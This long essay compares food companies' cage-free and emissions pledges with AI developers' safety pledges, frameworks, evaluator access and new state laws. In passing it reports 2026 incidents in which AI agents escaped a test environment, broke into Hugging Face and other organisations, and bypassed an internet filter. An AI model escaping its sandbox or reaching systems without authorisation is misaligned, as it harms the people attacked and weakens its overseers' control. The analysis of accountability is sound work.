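Nobody appears to have run an experiment that randomly assigned companies to face pressure. One would be fairly easy to arrange. Campaign groups can't pursue every late company at once, so they could list similar companies, randomly choose which to pursue first, and compare their progress a year later with that of the companies not yet pursued. The groups would lose some freedom to pick the best target, and they may not think the knowledge is worth that.

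### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Climate policy has a much larger set of expired promises. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets came from CDP, which collects companies' answers to a yearly climate questionnaire. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

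| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the end date without having met it. This doesn't always mean the company failed, since some replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues could check the companies whose targets set an absolute amount of emissions, and found that 63% of them would have missed. If the same share applies to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 missed without reporting it, compared with 88 whose failure is on record. That would mean around 28% of all the companies missed their targets, and about 70% of the misses went unreported.

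Even the recorded failures drew little notice. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the failures. Companies that failed did not differ significantly from those that succeeded in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Companies had received better ratings and coverage for announcing their targets, but were generally not penalized for missing them.

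Only FedEx, Gildan Activewear and Kraft Heinz got press coverage, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2%, after adjusting for expected returns, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused the falls. If they did, the press coverage punished companies for being honest, and a manager at Kraft Heinz would have had a reason to be less open about failure when the egg deadline arrived.

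Some of the study's other findings resemble the record on egg pledges. Companies that received more press coverage on emissions achieved more of their targets and dropped fewer, which supports Baron's argument. Companies in countries that required environmental disclosure achieved a smaller share of their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under more scrutiny, dropping a target may be less damaging than missing it. That should worry campaigners who rely on progress figures, though countries with disclosure rules differ in many other ways.

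The 61% is close to the 64% of cage-free pledges that companies had fulfilled by February 2026, but that may be a coincidence. Companies also reported their own emissions, and those that set 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others in the database. The pandemic cut many companies' emissions in the final year, although the researchers still found a lack of penalties when they excluded the industries it hit hardest.

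Companies also replace missed emissions targets with later ones. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Burger King handled its egg pledge in much the same way.

### What Šimčikas expected in 2019

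In *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?*, written six years before the main egg deadline, Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities found that companies had met most of the pledges due by then. He warned that later pledges were at risk, especially in the United States, but gave no estimate of his own for the percentage that companies would keep.

Some of his evidence came from companies that had already fallen behind on their pledges. The British supermarket Sainsbury's promised in 2010 to raise standards for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, and won an award for the promise. Eight years later, less than 20% of the chicken it sold met a higher standard, and it abandoned the promise. Campaigners shamed it for a while and then stopped. He also cited the environmental group Forest Trends, which classed 151 of 760 company promises to remove deforestation from supply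 chains (20%) as dormant. This meant that the company had reported no progress although the deadline had passed, or that the promise was several years old and had never had a deadline.

He worried mainly about supply. American farmers kept about 57 million cage-free hens in 2019 and would need around 223 million, or 72% of the flock, by 2025. They ended 2025 with 140.5 million, having made about half of the required increase. He was also right to doubt Walmart's pledge, whose conditions he quoted in full, and to expect Europe to do better.

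Šimčikas also points out that the 2015 bird flu outbreak made ordinary eggs so expensive that cage-free eggs cost little more, and shoppers bought them. Grocers saw those sales rise while campaigners were asking them for pledges. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many shoppers went back to them. Companies later blamed bird flu when they broke some of their pledges, without mentioning that, if Šimčikas is right, it had also helped produce them.

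He was less successful in judging companies that published no figures. He thought they were more likely to be behind, which is reasonable on average. But McDonald's, which had reported nothing new, announced a few months later that a third of its American eggs were cage-free.

The two numerical forecasts he quoted came from groups that advise donors. Animal Charity Evaluators forecast that companies would honour 53% of all welfare pledges, with a range from 31% to 86%. Founders Pledge gave companies a 60% chance of following through on cage-free pledges and a 30% chance on broiler pledges.

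| | Founders Pledge's estimate | Fulfilled by February 2026, of pledges due |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | 60% | 64%, but only about a third of those due in 2025 |
| Broilers | 30% | 6% |

The egg forecast looks excellent across all pledges but worse for those due in 2025, which were the most in doubt. It may still prove right if enough of the late companies fulfil their pledges. The broiler forecast was too optimistic, even though it assumed that most broiler pledges would fail.

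Šimčikas wanted campaigners to put more pressure on companies that broke their promises, and suggested suing some for false advertising, as Animal Outlook has now done. He also warned that if many pledges failed in the same year, each company would probably get less bad publicity. One reader of *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* doubted that the movement had enough power to enforce pledges by shaming companies, and worried that trying would spoil relations with them. Another reader reported that The Humane League had just tried shaming Hilton, which had missed its deadline in some of the 19 countries its pledge covered and wouldn't say where or why. Hilton adopted a worldwide cage-free policy in less than 24 hours. That campaign targeted only one company, though, and took place six years before more than a thousand pledges fell due together.

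## What AI developers have done with their safety pledges

AI developers made their best-known safety pledges in 2023 or later. They have kept some, at least formally, and have narrowed or withdrawn others. Most of these pledges are harder to check than a cage-free pledge because they have no deadline and no single figure would show whether a company had kept them.

### The eight White House commitments

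In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments, reward outsiders who find flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

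The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did, and some of the promises were too vague to check, such as the one in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could argue for a while that it had not yet built a model the text covered.

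In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their colleagues.

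The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five got at most two points out of three, so the average can't be above 21%.

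These scores measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. Developers have good reason, for example, not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

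Even an accurate score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anything. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which a company selling models would want to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government. They shared it through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Developers were also slow to give the British government access to their models. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four of them agreed to let outsiders test new models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

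### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later said the company had not kept the promise. In August 2024 chief executive Sam Altman reaffirmed the 20% commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By then it was for "safety measures", a broader category that could include routine product testing before launch.

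This could have been one of the easiest AI pledges to check, because companies meter their computing power closely. But only OpenAI knew how much it had and how much the safety researchers received. The amount pledged also depends heavily on whether the 20% referred to the chips OpenAI had in 2023 or to a total that kept growing. The public had only the conflicting accounts of Leike, a former employee, and the chief executive. Leike was well placed to know, and OpenAI would have answered him better by publishing a usage figure than by making a second promise.

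### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are closer to a cage-free pledge, because they had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had met it. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by a summit in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Such a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

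The companies also agreed that each framework would say at what threshold a risk would become "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields. Each company could set its own thresholds, but it agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it had eleven entries: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI had published only a draft. The Chinese developer 01.AI was among the signatories that had published nothing. By December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia had brought the total to twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At most 60% of the twenty signatories therefore had a framework ten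 months after the deadline. Some of those that joined late may have had little time to write one, since the British government was still adding names to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025.

In the week after the summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test, comparing the frameworks with the wording of the pledge. It found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not met every part of the pledge. METR counts Meta's framework as published, so a company's result can depend heavily on which test is used.

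### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

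Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then describes a roadmap of safety goals and a series of published risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers "commitments related to competitors". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

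Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, fixing what hadn't and making its decisions easier to scrutinise. It dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, they would build the most advanced models and the world might be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and that a company should set itself ambitious goals instead.

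In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treated the change as a question of trust, replying that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The competition argument may well be right, but it would have applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. A pledge to pause only if others paused would have been weaker but more honest. Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments, so he isn't contradicting himself. But people who relied on the pledge could not have known that someone who joined later would judge it a mistake.

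The rewrite also seems to conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Signatories promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, and the commitments make no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its half-yearly AI Safety Index. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reports that the institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop. The institute feared that each such change would press other companies to lower their standards too.

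Anthropic still got the best grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, and that no company got an A in any of them. The grades are the panel's judgement of each company's overall safety effort, not a measure of how many promises it kept. Four of the nine, including xAI and Mistral, didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades. In early December, this edition was still the newest on the institute's website.

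### What the new policy has produced

Anthropic has met at least one of the dated goals that replaced the old commitments. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who look for such weaknesses for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with results from its reward programmes between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the target, date and test in advance, which most of the 2023 promises lacked.

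The policy then faced a harder test. One of its thresholds is met when AI speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold.

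METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold, and that Anthropic was late to recognise this. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. This is a much better check than any of the earlier pledges received, because METR saw internal data and a private version of the report, and disagreed with the company in public.

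Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but he acknowledged that the secrecy also protects Anthropic commercially.

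The 2023 policy required a developer to pause if it reached the next level without adequate safeguards. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate in November, so the 2023 policy might not have required a pause either.

### Why developers held back in 2026

Developers did stop or delay work several times in 2026.

| Month | What the company held back | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
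| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company in July |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused more training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had got around an internet filter |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly in internal tests |
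| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

In the July attack, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the problem to two months earlier, when models in training learned how to reach the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the attack. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

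Anthropic's models also broke into other people's systems, and the company had reported four cases by the end of September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

News reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an agent that bypassed a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its models had already done. The same is true of its August pause and probably of Anthropic's.

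A prior pledge may have played some part in two of OpenAI's decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in early August the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level for cyber risk, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, but OpenAI acted less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may have been its main reason.

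GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and that OpenAI dropped the release planned for October. The company tested the model before release and held it back because of the result, as developers have promised to do since 2023. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny at the time.

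Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that the company says was unrelated to an incident or a bad test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive published on 30 November, describes the steps the company had taken on its own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October.

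Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it paused. This counts in the company's favour, and it suggests that the people running a developer can matter more than its written policy. It also means the restraint lasts only as long as those people want it to. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, and Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

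### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, after a summer of incidents, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Neither company set a deadline for full access.

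| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Accenture, named on 18 September | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed by 16 November |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's", details unsettled in September | Different for each group, with limits on contact with staff |
| Control over reports | In October, reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators | May ask for redactions |

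Within a week, Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would watch models during training, talk directly to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years.

Accenture was a poor choice if the aim was to convince sceptics. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. METR is more independent financially because it takes no money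 from AI companies, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fulfil the September promise, because it began earlier and McCandlish said it was separate.

OpenAI took two months and chose evaluators that drew less criticism, but the terms of the arrangement drew plenty. Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). They can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).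 OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues could do little of their job, so this falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The terms do improve on the company's earlier practice. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. Under the new terms, Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

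Staff may still be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that, but employees who believe it will be careful around the evaluators whatever the contracts allow.

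### The White House accord

On 29 September, between the September promises and OpenAI's contracts, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second White House agreement. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, partner "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which sets no date for any of the four commitments.

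The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method. The four commitments also don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so the public may not learn whether a signatory kept its promise. This was also the main weakness of the 2023 commitments.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four contracts supported its commitments under the accord. The claim is fair, because the accord calls only for an independent evaluator and doesn't cover an employee's access. But thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI had made both promises within three weeks, and its statement addressed only the easier one.

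Even with better access, evaluators will be limited by their methods, which are still immature. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, interviewed in WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. The published reports of the OpenAI evaluators will be the first evidence of what they can do. If Apollo's team started in mid-November and stays for the planned four months, it will finish around March 2027.

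## Whether the egg record predicts what AI developers will do

A cage-free pledge is fairly easy to check because eggs can be counted and the target is 100% by a stated year. Companies usually report their own figures, but the supplier knows what the buyer ordered, an auditor can compare invoices with farm certificates, and a shopper can read the carton. Kroger could lower its target, but it could hardly claim to sell only cage-free eggs while eggs from caged hens were on its shelves.

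AI developers' pledges vary much more than egg pledges do. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is about as easy to check as an egg pledge, because it had a deadline and anyone can look for the document. But each company decides what goes into its framework, so METR could count Meta's as published while The Midas Project found that it fell short.

The promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is harder to check. The company defines that access by contract and has set no deadline it could miss. The evaluators will notice if the company shuts them out, but they may not be free to publish everything they learn.

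A promise to stop at a danger threshold is the hardest kind to enforce. The developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If it broke the promise, it would carry on training, which would look normal from outside. Walmart similarly judged for itself whether the supply and price conditions on its egg pledge had been met. In both cases, an honest judgment could cost the company a lot of money. METR found that Anthropic was slow to recognise an early warning threshold, which is the kind of mistake this arrangement makes likely, even if everyone involved is sincere.

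| | Cage-free eggs | Publish a framework | Admit evaluators | Stop at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the terms | The company, using common housing standards | Governments and companies jointly, but each company writes its own contents | The company, by contract | The company |
| Who can see a breach | Suppliers, auditors, sometimes shoppers | Anyone | The evaluators | Staff, perhaps evaluators |
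| By when | Usually 2025 | February 2025 | No date | Whenever a model reaches the threshold |
| Can the company rewrite it first? | Yes, but others keep copies | Not the shared text, but it can rewrite its framework | Yes, by narrowing the contract | Yes, as Anthropic did |

The AI pledges that outsiders can check most easily are also the easiest to keep. Any count of kept AI pledges will therefore tend to make developers look more reliable than they are, much as EggTrack's averages overstate food companies' progress by leaving out those that publish nothing.

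### What the new laws make enforceable

Several governments have begun to turn parts of these pledges into legal duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in over $500 million a year to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, companies face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking their own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty.

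The act leaves most of a framework's contents to the company. It lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If food companies had been under a law like this, Kroger could still have cut its goal from 100% to 70%, because it published the new goal and its reasons. Land O'Lakes would have broken the law by deleting its pledge without replacing it.

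Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Even if its Responsible Scaling Policy counted as its framework under the act, the law required only that Anthropic publish the new text and argue for it, which it did anyway.

SB 53 does more about honesty. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Subway said for years that it was on track without publishing a figure. An AI developer that falsely made a similar claim about its framework would risk a penalty. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That may well happen in interviews and blog posts, but a large developer can't go silent, because it must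 publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that legislators rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Like California's law, the bill published by the New York State Senate requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

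Both states define such incidents narrowly. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer itself in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Illinois has added a requirement closer to a farm audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the state's act, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. The developer still chooses the auditor, and redactions could remove the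 most useful evidence, as they did from METR's work at Anthropic.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws, because its duties don't depend on what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but a developer that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act.

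| Law | Applies from | What it makes enforceable | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publishing and following a framework, explaining changes, honest statements about compliance | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, most duties from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
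| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Testing models and reducing risks, whatever the company has promised | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer. California's fine for selling eggs from caged hens is far smaller, and supermarkets obey that law. But an inspector can trace a carton to a farm with cages, while a court would have to decide whether a developer had followed a document it wrote itself. A company lawyer who expects a dispute over that will want the document to be vague. The state laws could therefore make developers keep more of their promises but also encourage them to promise less.

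The state AI laws, like the egg laws, face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's egg farmers joined their state's side in court because they had already paid for new barns. The AI laws have no comparable group of defenders yet, though the Illinois audits will give some auditors a business reason to want that law to survive.

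### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The record on eggs and broilers suggests four things about AI pledges. The table puts each in a form that somebody could check later.

| What food companies did | Prediction for AI developers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ahold Delhaize agreed to publish sales figures but kept its later deadline | By the end of 2027, OpenAI's evaluators have published findings, but no developer has stopped frontier training for three months because its own framework required it | A developer does stop for that reason, or the evaluators publish nothing |
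| Albertsons and Land O'Lakes removed their promises from public view | Developers drop most of their less formal promises without announcing it | Developers announce most such changes |
| Companies blamed bird flu, a risk they already knew about when they pledged | The next developer to weaken a safety limit blames rivals or another problem that existed when it set the limit | It gives a reason that is new |
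| Six of eight state egg bans survived the 2025 price rise, while companies kept about a third of that year's pledges | At the end of 2027, at least two of the three state AI laws are still in force, and at least one signatory of the White House accord has no outside auditor or evaluator | Two of the laws fall, or all six signatories have one |

Developers have so far kept easy promises to disclose information more often than they have kept harder ones. In the White House study, companies scored far better on reporting what their models can do than on protecting model weights. About a dozen developers have published frameworks, but four of the leading developers have weakened or dropped their red lines.

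The clearest evidence against the egg comparison is that OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. Anthropic's delay is especially hard to reconcile with the comparison, because no incident prompted it and the company had already given up its promise to hold back. The prediction uses three months because American developers are seldom further apart than that, so a company could lose its lead by pausing that long.

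The evidence on whether companies drop pledges quietly is mixed. OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment became a promise of computing power for "safety measures", and when the company announced its evaluators, it didn't mention Altman's broader promise about access. But Anthropic explained its change at length, and among the grocers, Walmart and Kroger were also open about theirs. Corporate emissions targets are a better guide because there were more of them, and more than three times as many disappeared as were reported as failed. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks, so they should become more likely to quietly reverse promises made elsewhere, such as in interviews or at summits.

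Almost any company would rather blame its rivals than itself, so if developers did the same, it would be weak evidence that the egg record predicts their behavior. A narrower prediction is that developers will blame a problem they could have foreseen. Anthropic already had competitors when it promised in 2023 to pause, just as McDonald's and Chick-fil-A had seen a bird flu outbreak shortly before they made their pledges. Holden Karnofsky is a partial exception, because he said that the specific commitments had been a mistake.

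It is too early to say whether the AI laws will outlast the voluntary pledges. So far legislators have weakened them mainly before they took effect. Amendments to California's SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to change it. The prediction about auditors stops at the end of 2027 because Illinois will start requiring outside audits on January 1, 2028, after which it would be hard to tell a voluntary audit from a compulsory one.

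### How AI developers differ from egg buyers

There are too few leading AI developers to predict from the egg record what percentage of them will keep their pledges. About 1,100 companies had pledges due in 2025, so no single company could change the fulfilment rate much. With five leading AI developers, if one chief executive changed his mind, the rate would change by 20 percentage points.

The losses from keeping a pledge also differ in kind. A grocer that goes cage-free before its rivals loses some money on eggs and can win the customers back later, but a developer that stops training may fall behind permanently, or its managers may at least fear that it will. The closest case among the animal pledges is probably the Better Chicken Commitment, which eight British restaurant companies left together when some of them had only the most expensive change left to make. That suggests developers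 will be less likely to keep a promise to pause than food companies were to keep their promises about eggs.

Another difference is that AI developers have more reason to revise their pledges, so a simple count of broken promises would be unfair to them. A hen needs about the same space in 2026 as she did in 2016, so a company has no welfare reason to rewrite a cage-free pledge. AI models change within months, and a policy written in 2023 may cover the wrong dangers, so some rewriting is sensible. A revision counts against a developer when it weakens the requirements for the same danger, particularly if the developer's models are close to the old limit.

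Many AI pledges also came from companies or governments without a campaign. If Ahold misses its 2026 milestone, the groups that negotiated it can immediately start protesting again. Anthropic made its 2023 promise without a campaign, so no group had one to resume when the company withdrew it. But a company that volunteers a promise may mean it more than one that makes a promise to end a protest.

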